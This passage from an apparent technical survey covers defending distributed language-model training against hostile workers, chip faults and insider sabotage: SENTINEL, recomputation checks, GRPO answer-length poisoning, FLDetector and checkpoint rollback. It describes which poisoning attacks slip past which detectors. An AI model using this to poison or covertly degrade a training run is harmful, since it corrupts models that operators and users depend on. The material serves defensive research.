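Dolatabadi and colleagues ran tests of this kind for SENTINEL, a defence for pipeline parallelism. Robust aggregation rules don't work on the activations that pass between stages, because each worker is processing different text and combining their activations would mix up the examples. SENTINEL therefore uses trusted machines, called verifiers, to inspect each message on its way to the next stage.

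Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations from its stage:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)āₜ

where āₜ is the average of the workers' activations at step t and β is 0.9. It keeps a similar average for the gradients that travel back through the pipeline, with β at 0.8. The running average matters because a single step is too noisy to serve as a reference. In a test where workers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, comparing messages with the current step's average alone caused so many false alarms that only 23% of the flagged workers were hostile.

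The verifier measures how far each message is from the running average in four ways. It computes the average absolute difference, the squared difference after standardising both sets of numbers, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the difference between the overall distributions of values. It flags a message if any of these distances Γ is too unusual:

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the distances of honest-looking messages over the last 100 steps. Suppose these are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With the conventional k = 1.5, the verifier flags any distance of 0.7 or less, or 1.3 or more. SENTINEL then adjusts k to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, such as 1%.

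Corrupted activations can make honest workers in later stages look faulty, so a verifier that flags a message warns the verifiers in those stages. They attribute any anomalies in that batch to the earlier stage and leave their own averages unchanged. During the backward pass, the affected workers receive the running average of the gradients instead of corrupted ones. Training continues at its normal pace, so the attacker gets no sign that it has been caught.

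Honest workers sometimes process unusual text, so a single flag does not normally lead to a ban. SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations and cancels one violation after 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a worker immediately if a deviation is more than 100 times the threshold.

### How well SENTINEL works

In the main experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter language model on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. A quarter of the workers in each stage were hostile. Without an attack, the final validation loss was 3.82. The table gives the loss under selected attacks, along with SENTINEL's F1 score, which combines the share of banned workers who were hostile with the share of hostile workers who were banned.

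| What hostile workers sent | F1 score | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations with noise designed to look normal | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with every entry equal to one | 94% | 10.63 | 3.82 |
| Gradients with noise designed to look normal | 88% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
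| Gradients with every sign reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have ruined the model, but it missed some weaker ones completely. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the effect of undetected workers as negligible, which is too generous for an operator worried about subtle degradation, because a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 means about 19% higher perplexity on ordinary text. Their theorem bounds how far undetected workers can move the final model, but the bound grows in proportion to the detection threshold.

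Dolatabadi and colleagues cite F1 scores above 90% in their introduction and above 85% in their conclusion, but SENTINEL scored 79.6% on their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 176 workers and faced a mixture of activation attacks. SENTINEL missed 31% of the hostile workers in that run, though the damage was small, with a loss of 3.71 compared with 3.67 in a run without attackers. On a model with 1.2 billion parameters, SENTINEL flagged about five honest workers for every three hostile ones during the attack with old activations.

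In most of these tests, only a quarter of the hostile workers attacked at any one time. SENTINEL remained effective when up to 60% of them attacked together, but false alarms rose sharply above that level. An attacker who copied SENTINEL's running average and gradually drifted away from it failed, because honest workers still supplied most of the true average.

### The conditions SENTINEL needs

SENTINEL relies on trusted verifiers, honest workers in the first and last stages, an honest majority in every stage, and an opening period with no attackers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the experiments. Agora meets several of these conditions. Pluralis ran the first and last stages and the first 5,000 steps itself. The trainers that coordinate the pipeline already carry every message between stages, so they could act as verifiers if the operator controlled them. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate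 that renting a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics card.

An honest majority in every stage is harder to guarantee than an honest majority overall, because hostile workers may end up concentrated in one stage. Suppose the operator randomly assigns workers to p stages of d workers each. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of hostile workers is no more than

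b = dp/2 − p√((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For five stages of 16 workers and a probability of 95%, the formula allows nine hostile workers out of 80, or 11%. For 16 stages of eight workers, as in the main experiment, it gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A run may withstand more hostile workers in practice, but operators of long pipelines with few copies of each stage should not rely on random assignment alone.

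SENTINEL also does not check the weights that workers average within each stage, so that step still needs a robust aggregation rule. When Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with such a rule, its F1 score was 87% with Krum and 83% with Bulyan, and training still worked. They leave backdoors to other defences.

### Recomputing a random sample

Another approach is to repeat some of the work exactly. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues designed such checks for data-parallel runs in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021). Their method needs no trusted server, but all participants must have access to the same training data.

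A public random seed determines which examples each participant uses, so anyone can recompute another participant's gradient. Participants publish a hash (a digital fingerprint) of their gradient before they exchange it, which prevents them from changing it later. After each step, they jointly draw random numbers that no one can predict or control. The draw selects some participants to recompute someone else's gradient instead of calculating their own in the next step. If the hash of the recomputed gradient does not match the published one, the checker accuses the other participant, and everyone repeats the calculation. The group then bans the offender, or the accuser if the accusation was false.

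Random checks take time to catch an attacker, so the method also limits the damage at each step. Each participant combines one slice of the gradient using centred clipping, and the others use a random test to verify the result. An attacker then has to act many times to do serious harm. If the chance of an honest check is q per step, the chance of avoiding detection over k attacked steps is

(1 − q)ᵏ

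If an attacker has a 1% chance of being caught at each attacked step (q = 1%), it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 such steps, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier and on ALBERT-large, a small language model. In the ALBERT-large test, almost half the participants were hostile.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that random checks are too slow for pipelines, where false activations can ruin a model within a few steps. The checks would also be awkward in a run like Covenant-72B, because recomputing one update would require the participant's optimizer state, its buffer of unsent changes, and about 20 minutes on eight data-centre processors. Matching fingerprints requires different machines to produce exactly the same numbers. Lidin and colleagues objected in 2025 that exact checks forbid useful departures from the instructions,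 such as training on more text than the organisers assigned.

### Answers from strangers in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a language model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the answers that score well. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in a decentralised setting. Participants generate several answers to each question and share them as text. Each participant then scores the answers and trains its own model on them. The advantage of answer i is

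Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing to solving the problem.

In one denial-of-service attack, one of four participants asked the model each question 80 times and shared the longest answer among those with the highest reward. Within 100 rounds of training on school mathematics problems, the honest participants' models were giving answers more than twice as long as before. Every later answer then takes more computation, but the attack need not make any of them wrong, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would miss it.

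Neither of the two defences that Blagoev and colleagues tested stopped this attack. One checks that every token is among the shared model's 50 most likely choices, and the long answers passed because that model had written them. The other uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each answer, and the long answers passed because they were correct. In another test, this judge rejected about a quarter of good solutions, so using it can discard honest contributors' work.

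Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting the length of answers for each type of task, although a strict limit may also cut off honest answers to hard questions. They also describe a stricter check for participants who all use the same model. If the random seed is public and the computation is exactly repeatable, anyone can regenerate an answer and confirm it. The organisers would have to assign the seed, since an attacker could otherwise try 80 seeds and keep the one that gave the longest answer.

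### Cost, trust and remaining gaps

| Check | Main cost | What the operator must trust | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Computing losses for a few updates per round | The validator | Pushes that barely change the loss, or one bad update from a well-rated participant |
| Agora's admission and monitoring | Running the key stages and the averaging | The software check and workers' own reports | False weights or activations from an admitted worker |
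| SENTINEL | Inexpensive verifiers between stages | Verifiers, an honest opening period and a majority in each stage | Weak gradient attacks and false weights |
| Random recomputation | Workers' time spent on checks | An honest majority and exactly repeatable work | A limited number of attacks before detection |
| Judging answers in reinforcement learning | Running another model on every answer | The judge | Correct but needlessly long answers |

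Agora's approach requires the operator to supply the most hardware. Pluralis ran 44 workers of its own alongside about 60 contributors, and its first and last stages alone made up 30% of the run's computing power. Repeating all the work, which Lu and colleagues proposed for pipelines in 2024, would catch more than any check in the table but halve training speed.

In a data-parallel run, loss tests and a robust aggregation rule work well together, because the tests can remove useless or plainly harmful participants while the rule limits the influence of the rest. A pipeline-parallel run needs both a check on the messages between stages and a robust rule for averaging weights within each stage. In either kind of run, the operator could use exact recomputation mainly for new participants and those with borderline scores. It should also recompute some work chosen at random, because an attacker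 can learn to keep its scores away from the borderline.

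## Telling an attack from an ordinary training fault

Large training runs often break down without an attack. Meta's run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Avraham and colleagues note that most came from faulty graphics processors or memory. An operator who sees the loss jump, or progress fall behind schedule, should first look for an ordinary fault, using checks that would also expose an attacker. Before restarting, the operator should save the current weights, the logs and, in a shared run, each worker's updates, because a restart can overwrite this evidence.

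### Comparing the run with a prediction

Developers of large models usually train several smaller ones first and fit a formula to their final losses. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The small runs supply the values of E, A, B, a and b. The formula predicts the loss at the end of a run. Earlier on, the loss is higher because the learning rate has not yet come down, so the operator should compare the curve with those of the smaller models at the same point in their schedules.

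When the training loss departs from its predicted curve, tests on held-out text (text kept out of training) can narrow down the cause. If the training loss jumps on one batch and the held-out loss doesn't change, the batch was probably unusual and did little harm. If both rise and stay high, the weights have got worse. If the training loss falls faster than predicted but the held-out loss does not, the model may be seeing the same text again, for example because training restarted from the wrong position in the data. A fall in accuracy on a single subject suggests a problem with the sources for that subject.

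The operator should run these tests on its own machines, because in an open run a hostile worker can report a false loss as easily as it can send a false update.

### Replaying the suspect steps

The next check is to rerun training from the last checkpoint before the trouble, on trusted machines with the same code, data and random seed. If the original run recorded a hash of the weights after every step, the first step where the hashes differ is the best estimate of when the trouble began. This can be much earlier than the jump in the loss.

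Exact matching requires repeatable arithmetic, which large runs do not get automatically. Computers round results, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Machines that add up gradients in whatever order they arrive will produce slightly different weights each time, even if they all work properly. The operator can then compare only the general course of the loss, which is enough to tell whether a large jump recurs but not whether a small bias does.

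| Result of the replay | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The jump comes back | The data, the code or the training settings | Change one of them at a time |
| The jump does not come back | A faulty machine, a false update or a software error that depends on timing | Search among the original machines |
| Every replay is different | Unrepeatable arithmetic or an uncontrolled random seed | Fix this before drawing conclusions |

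A federated server cannot repeat a worker's training because it does not have the worker's data. If it has stored the updates, it can repeat the aggregation with one worker left out at a time and test each resulting model on trusted examples. When several hostile workers send similar updates, leaving out one changes little, so the server should also try leaving out groups. Secure aggregation prevents this check because the server can recover only the sum of the updates.

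### Finding the batch, code change or machine

If the jump comes back, the operator can replace the suspect batches and replay again. This test must start from the original checkpoint, because a batch's gradient depends on the current weights and the same text may be harmless to a different model. If new batches do not help, the operator can test earlier versions of the code. Testing the middle version and discarding half the candidates each time finds the faulty change among 100 in at most seven tests.

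The same halving works on machines. Finding one faulty processor in a cluster of 16,384 takes 14 tests, provided the fault appears every time.

| Cause | Usual signs | Replay on trusted machines |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | A sudden jump in the loss and the length of the gradient, often followed by recovery | Comes back, and a lower learning rate may prevent it |
| Bad data | Trouble begins when a certain source enters the batches | Comes back until the operator replaces the batches |
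| Software error | Trouble begins after a code change or a restart | Comes back with the same code but not with a correct version |
| Failing chip | Invalid numbers, brief jumps, or no visible sign | Does not come back |
| False updates | Anything from a collapse to a slow drift | Does not come back without the hostile workers |

In a replay, poisoned data behaves like ordinary bad data, and sabotaged code behaves like a software error. The replay can therefore locate a fault without showing whether it was deliberate. To establish intent, the operator needs records of who supplied the data or changed the code.

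### Chips that return wrong numbers

A processor that keeps running but returns wrong numbers causes silent data corruption, which is harder to find than a crash. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six training interruptions to this cause, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These figures can include only the corruption that someone noticed.

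Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, using a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. Healthy machines gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

To see where errors began, the researchers compared the healthy and faulty machines' results after each component of the model, then replaced the faulty results with the healthy ones before continuing. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values in one component were wrong, but three machines made no errors in this test. Errors often came in bursts, and some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large or too small.

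In a second test, they let each training step finish before comparing the gradients and correcting the weights. The error's length was never more than 5.1% of the true gradient's. In a third test, they corrected nothing and let the errors build up. The faulty machines' weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machines, but their training losses stayed almost identical. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift about as fast as most of the others.

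Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On one question set, however, the loss jumped sharply on three machines. Two recovered, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the resulting model answered no questions correctly.

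Each machine in the study trained on its own, which makes the errors more visible than in a large cluster, where averaging over many workers would dilute them. The loss did not jump during pretraining, although other developers have seen jumps in longer runs. The results still give good reason to doubt that a normal loss curve means healthy hardware.

Testing can also hide a fault. One machine rarely made errors when Ma and colleagues compared results after every component, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They think the extra comparisons reduced the load on the chips, which made errors rarer. An operator should therefore test a suspect machine under its normal load, for long enough to catch a burst of errors, using a calculation with a known answer. In an open run, a pass shows that the hardware works but doesn't rule out an attack by its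 owner, because an attacker who recognises the test can compute it correctly.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied intermittent faults in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The faults showed up as invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, and as brief jumps in the loss, gradient norm or attention scores. Their detector checks for these signs and recomputes the latest step when it finds them. This works because an intermittent fault is unlikely to recur in the same calculation.

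Recomputing every calculation would double the work, so it helps to know which ones matter most. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two small language models. Of the errors in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys, from which a model computes attention scores, did the most lasting damage. The researchers' method recomputes that part and applies simpler checks to the rest. It kept training close to normal and added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. Ma and colleagues found that checksums on matrix multiplications did not detect real faults reliably, and concluded that recomputation may be the best solution.

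### Sabotage by an insider

In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company confirmed that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied that he had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also called rumours of 8,000 affected processors and losses above $10 million seriously exaggerated, according to *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

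ByteDance sued him that November for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

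The extent of the interference is disputed. The former intern said in an October 2026 podcast that he had intervened about five times over roughly ten days, using a program that stopped or stalled the jobs of one fellow intern, who he said had been taking other people's resources. He denies having touched anyone else's experiments. Several former colleagues say the interference lasted about four months and disrupted two projects, one of them the video model Goku. They also allege that some of the altered code made faults impossible to replay, according to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

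By the colleagues' account, the team spent months rereading logs and rerunning jobs on different machines. The faults did not appear every time, so when a run went well after a change, nobody could tell whether the change had fixed the problem. At the end of July, a team member looking into another failure noticed by chance that the data-loading code on one machine had been altered, and the team then used the login records to narrow the search. An operator can make such discoveries routine by comparing the software on every machine with an approved copy before each job starts, and by keeping the login and change records where the people who run the jobs cannot edit them.

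A robust aggregation rule would not have helped on either account. The intern said his program stopped or stalled jobs, and a stopped job sends no updates to combine. The colleagues said he altered the training code. A robust rule depends on most workers computing honestly and on the server applying their combined update as intended, but someone who can edit the shared code can make every worker err in the same way, change the step after aggregation, or switch off the rule.

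Like ByteDance's case, a separate criminal case in Beijing reached a court, which sentenced an engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging AI models, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026).

### Checking workers against their own history

When the fault seems to come from a worker's updates, the server can look for evidence across many rounds. FLDetector, a method that Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, describe, predicts what each worker should send next. An honest worker's gradient changes mainly because the shared model has moved, so the server can estimate the new one from the old:

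predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (θ(t) − θ(t−1))

Here gᵢ(t) is worker i's update in round t, θ(t) is the shared model, and H describes how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. H is too large to compute exactly, so the server approximates it from earlier rounds. The server flags a worker whose updates don't match its predictions over several rounds.

Suppose a model has one parameter, H is 2, and the parameter has just fallen by 0.1. An honest worker that last sent 1.0 should now send about 0.8, so if it sends 0.83, it misses the prediction by only 0.03. An attacker that last sent −0.9 should now send −1.1. If it instead sends −0.5, a new false update chosen to suit the current round, it misses the prediction by 0.6.

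One test compares each worker's updates only with that worker's past updates, which is useful when workers hold different data. A children's hospital's updates can differ from every other hospital's and still be consistent with its own earlier ones. But the test measures inconsistency, not intent, so a failing chip that makes errors in bursts could look like an attack. A worker that trains on small batches or rejoins after a long absence is also hard to predict from its past updates.

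The evidence for FLDetector is mixed. Cao and colleagues tried using its approximation of H, which is the same for every worker, to rebuild poisoned models, and found that the rebuilt model could be little better than random guessing. This suggests that FLDetector's predictions are rough, although detection needs less accuracy than rebuilding because it only has to separate large mismatches from small ones. FLDetector also failed to detect PoisonedFL, whose updates are highly consistent. Cao and colleagues add that detectors of this kind need many updates for a confident result, and that the attacker has often already poisoned the model by then.

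### How many flagged workers are hostile

Even an accurate detector can accuse more honest workers than hostile ones if few workers are hostile. Suppose a run has 330 workers, as many as contributed to Agora, and three are hostile. The detector catches 90% of hostile workers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it flags

3 × 0.90 = 2.7 hostile workers

327 × 0.01 ≈ 3.3 honest workers

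so only about 45% of the flagged workers are hostile. With 30 hostile workers, the same detector would flag 27 of them and three honest ones, and a flag would be right 90% of the time. The operator therefore cannot interpret a flag without some estimate of how common attackers are.

Repeating the test every round makes the problem worse if one flag is enough for a ban. With an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, an honest worker has a 63% chance of at least one in 100 rounds, and the run would ban about 207 of its 327 honest workers. SENTINEL avoids this by normally requiring several violations before a ban.

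A second test on the flagged workers helps much more, provided its mistakes have different causes from the first test's. If the two tests have the same error rates and make mistakes independently, about 2.4 hostile workers and 0.03 honest ones would fail both on average. A similar statistical test would not achieve this, because an honest worker with unusual data would probably fail both. Recomputing the worker's update is a better second test, and it is practical because only about six workers need checking instead of 330.

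The operator's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Leaving six workers out of the average while checking them removes less than 2% of the run's workers. The operator needs stronger evidence to ban them permanently or accuse them in public. In a consortium of ten hospitals, even a temporary exclusion could remove the only data on some group of patients.

### Why slow damage is hardest to see

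An operator can compare training before and after a sudden jump. When the damage is slow and starts early, the operator has no earlier period of normal training to compare against, and no unattacked run to use instead.

The prediction formula is a poor substitute when an attack raises the loss only slightly. Suppose the term B/Dᵇ is 0.10 at the planned end of training, with b = 0.3, and an attack raises the final loss by 0.01. By the same formula, training on 27% less text would have had the same effect, so the damage is substantial. But a prediction extrapolated from much smaller models can easily be wrong by more than 0.01. Measuring the loss more often reduces the noise in the measurement but not the error in the prediction.

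A second full run would be too expensive for most operators, and it might not show whether the first was corrupted. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a healthy machine with the training examples in a different order, the model changed its answers to 57% of the questions in a mathematics set. Faulty machines changed no more answers than that, so two uncorrupted runs can differ as much as a corrupted run and an uncorrupted one.

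Exact recomputation tests whether a calculation was correct, so it doesn't require knowing how good the model should be. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare worker that repeats the work of one other worker at each step and compares the gradients. With 60 workers, the spare adds about one sixtieth to the computation. If it chooses its target at random, a worker that sends a false gradient at every step has less than a 1% chance of going undetected for 300 steps, however small the error. This method requires repeatable arithmetic and access to each worker's data, which rules out most federated learning. It also misses poisoned examples and sabotaged code, since the spare worker would process the same examples with the same code and get the same result.

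## Rolling training back to a clean checkpoint

An operator who expels a hostile worker or deletes a poisoned source prevents further harm, but the harm already done stays in the weights. The operator can continue from the damaged model and hope that honest training repairs it, or go back to a checkpoint from before the attack and redo the training from there.

### Why removing the attacker is not enough

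After T steps, the weights are the starting weights minus everything that training has subtracted from them:

θ(T) = θ(0) − γ(F₀ + F₁ + … + F_{T−1})

Here Fₜ is the combined update at step t. A false contribution that was accepted at step 5,000 is still part of the sum at step 50,000, even if the worker who sent it has since left.

Subtracting the false contributions afterwards does not recover the model that honest training would have produced, even if the operator logged every one. Suppose a model has one parameter, the honest gradient equals the parameter's value, and the learning rate is 0.1. Starting from 1.0, three honest steps take the parameter to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If an attacker adds 1 at the first step, the values become 1.9, 1.71 and 1.539. Subtracting 1 at the end leaves 0.539 instead of 0.729, because the honest workers computed their later gradients at the altered weights,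 and those steps had already removed part of what the attacker added.

The optimizer also carries contamination forward. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which in many large runs keeps 95% of its value at each step. A false gradient a thousand times the normal size raises that average about 50,000-fold, making the next honest updates to that parameter more than 200 times too small. The false gradient's contribution to the average takes about 210 steps to shrink to that of the honest gradients. Large runs usually clip their gradients, which makes such an extreme case unlikely.

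Compressing updates adds another place where the effects of an attack can persist. In Lidin and colleagues' Covenant-72B, each participant kept the part of its update that it had not sent and multiplied this remainder by 0.95 in every round. During an attack, the remainders that honest participants keep come from updates computed at contaminated weights. Any part that stays unsent takes 45 rounds, or 1,350 AdamW steps, to shrink below a tenth of its original size.

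### When honest training repairs the damage

Let δ be the gap between the attacked weights and the weights that honest training would have reached. Once the attack stops, each honest step changes the gap to approximately

δ(t+1) ≈ (I − γH) δ(t)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the honest loss and I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. If the loss is strongly convex, it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction. With a small enough learning rate, the gap then shrinks geometrically:

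‖δ(t)‖ ≤ (1 − γμ)ᵗ ‖δ(0)‖

If γμ is 0.001, the gap falls to a hundredth of its size in about 4,600 steps. Near the minimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the gap, so it falls to a hundredth in only about 2,300 steps. An operator training a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex, can therefore expel the attacker and continue training if a rollback would take more steps than the repair. This works only if enough steps remain and the learning rate is still high, since a rate ten times lower makes the repair ten times slower.

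Deep networks have no such guarantee. The gap stays the same in directions where the loss is flat, because H has no effect there, and it grows in directions where the loss curves downwards. If it grows, the model may settle at a worse minimum.

In *FL-WBC*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) used this formula to explain why the effects of some attacks on federated learning last after the attack stops. They call the gap the "attack effect on parameter". In their experiments, the attackers trained the shared model to mislabel a few chosen images, and made up five of the ten workers in each attacked round. With one image, the model still mislabelled it ten rounds later under both the median and the trimmed mean. With ten images, the effect lasted between five and nine rounds in all but one of the settings tested. In the successful attacks, the gap lay almost entirely in flat directions of the honest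 loss.

All of these were targeted attacks, and the result probably does not carry over to attacks that degrade overall accuracy. Moving the weights in a flat direction barely changes the loss on ordinary inputs, which suits an attacker who wants only one image misclassified. An attacker who wants to raise the loss on ordinary inputs has to move the weights to where it is higher, and honest gradients will usually move them back, though this may be slow if the slope is gentle. Sun and colleagues also propose having honest workers add noise to the parameters where their own loss is nearly flat. This removed the targeted effect within one round when workers had similar data and within five when they did not, and it lowered accuracy by less than five points.

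Tolpegin and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, tested an attack closer to general degradation. Hostile workers relabelled one class of images as another, so the model failed on ordinary pictures of that class without any trigger. When the attack stopped at round 75 of 200, the model recovered quickly and ended about as accurate on that class as a clean model, though a few CIFAR10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. Attacks that continued to the end did more lasting harm. When at least one hostile worker took part in the final round, the model recognised a smaller share of that class than when none did, by an average of 12 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 24 on pictures of clothing.

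For language models, the nearest evidence comes from accidental disturbances in training. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on a model for biology, describes several sudden jumps in the training loss that went away without intervention. The developers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent jump on held-out data and found no meaningful difference. But these jumps lasted only a few steps, and a model may be much harder to recover after an attack that has altered its training for thousands of steps.

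An operator can test whether the model recovers with further training before deciding whether to roll back. Suppose the loss is 0.10 above its expected value when the operator expels the attacker, and 500 steps on trusted workers reduce the excess to 0.08. If the excess keeps shrinking by a fifth every 500 steps, it will reach a tenth of its original size about 5,200 steps after the expulsion. Waiting is worthwhile if a rollback would mean repeating 7,000 steps, although recovery could stall partway.

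### Counting the steps lost

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. An attack begins at step 41,300, and the operator detects it at step 48,000. The latest clean checkpoint is from step 41,000, so going back to it discards 7,000 steps, of which 300 were honest steps before the attack and 6,700 came after it began.

If the system keeps only the five latest saves, the oldest is from step 44,000, and all five contain the attack. The operator would need to keep the latest eight to have a clean checkpoint to roll back to.

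More generally, let s be the save interval, d the detection delay and k the number of saves kept. The steps lost lie between d and d + s, and a clean save is certain to survive if

k ≥ d/s + 1

The table applies these rules to three delays. The shortest is the time a spare machine needs to have a 99% chance of catching a worker that cheats at every step, if it rechecks one of 60 workers per step. The longest assumes that an operator tests the model every 5,000 steps and waits for three bad results in a row.

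| Detection delay | Saves to keep, one per 1,000 steps | Most steps lost | Saves to keep, one per 250 steps | Most steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 274 | 2 | 1,274 | 3 | 524 |
| 6,700 | 8 | 7,700 | 28 | 6,950 |
| 15,000 | 16 | 16,000 | 61 | 15,250 |

When detection is slow, saving checkpoints more often hardly reduces the amount of training lost in a rollback but requires much more storage. A checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 95 GB, so eight need 760 GB and 28 need 2.7 TB.

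### Which checkpoints to keep

Keeping a few old checkpoints at wide intervals solves most of the storage problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a system that saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps and gradually deletes older ones, but keeps one about every 5,000 steps. In the example above, the checkpoint from step 40,000 would have survived, and going back to it would lose 8,000 steps instead of 7,000. With a permanent checkpoint every M steps, an operator loses at most d + M steps, however long the delay is.

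Nobody knows in advance how long an attack will go undetected. An operator can estimate this by adding hostile workers to a test run and timing the detection, but real attackers may be harder to notice. According to the dismissed intern's former colleagues at ByteDance, the team spent months looking for the cause of its failures.

The permanent saves should include the optimizer state. If it is missing or suspect, the operator may still be able to restart from the weights alone by raising the learning rate gradually. The K2 team deliberately discarded the optimizer state halfway through training its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. It brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps, and the run continued for another 239,000. The average loss rose from 0.88 just before the restart to 1.10 in the first 100 steps after it, but the training data changed at the same time, so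 it is unclear how much of the rise came from losing the optimizer state.

Keeping at least one more checkpoint than the formula requires is sensible, because checkpoints can be faulty. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a model with 120 billion parameters, describes a run whose newest checkpoint was unreadable after an error in saving one of its parts. The developers resumed from the checkpoint 100 steps earlier. An operator should also load each permanent checkpoint once to check that it works, and store a copy where the people and programs running the training cannot alter or delete it. Otherwise an insider could corrupt both the run and the checkpoints needed to repair it.

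### Finding the onset

To choose a checkpoint, the operator has to estimate when the attack began. Binary search, which programmers use to find a faulty code change, also works on saved models if the operator tests each model the search selects on trusted text. With 48 saved models, the search takes at most six tests.

A single test can mislead an operator who is searching for the onset of the damage. The K2 team's 3.7-billion-parameter model lost about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at one checkpoint, and had recovered by the next one tested. The training loss did not spike at that point. An operator who tested only that checkpoint would have searched the wrong half of the run, so operators should also test the neighbouring checkpoints before discarding either half.

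If the arithmetic is repeatable and the operator has the data, a more exact method is to rerun the 1,000 steps between one save and the next on trusted machines, then compare the result with the second save. The two match if nobody interfered during those steps, even if the weights were already damaged at the start. A binary search over 48 such intervals needs six reruns, or 6,000 steps of computation instead of 48,000. But it assumes that the attacker interfered in every interval after the onset. If someone attacked briefly at step 12,000 and again from step 41,300, the search would miss the first attack, because it would find an interval without interference near step 24,000 and then check only later ones.

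Participation records give a safer answer when the operator has identified the attacker. In Agora, the live network kept no history, so a monitoring service recorded at regular intervals which machines were present. Suppose such a log shows that the hostile worker processed its first example at step 39,500. The checkpoint from step 39,000 is free of that worker's influence, so the operator doesn't need to find out exactly when it turned hostile. Rolling back to that checkpoint discards 9,000 steps, 2,000 more than the ideal choice. For poisoned data, the equivalent is a record of which documents each batch contained. Neither record reveals an accomplice whom the operator has not caught.

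Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, accept a slightly contaminated checkpoint. Their server stores workers' updates from selected rounds. After identifying the hostile workers, it adds up their influence on each stored model and picks the latest model for which the total stays below a threshold, set at 30% of the honest workers' influence. In their tests, with 20 workers and 40 rounds, the chosen model came from rounds five to seven when few workers were hostile and from round two or three when half were. The choice of checkpoint alone therefore saved only a few rounds, though the method would save more if the attack started late.

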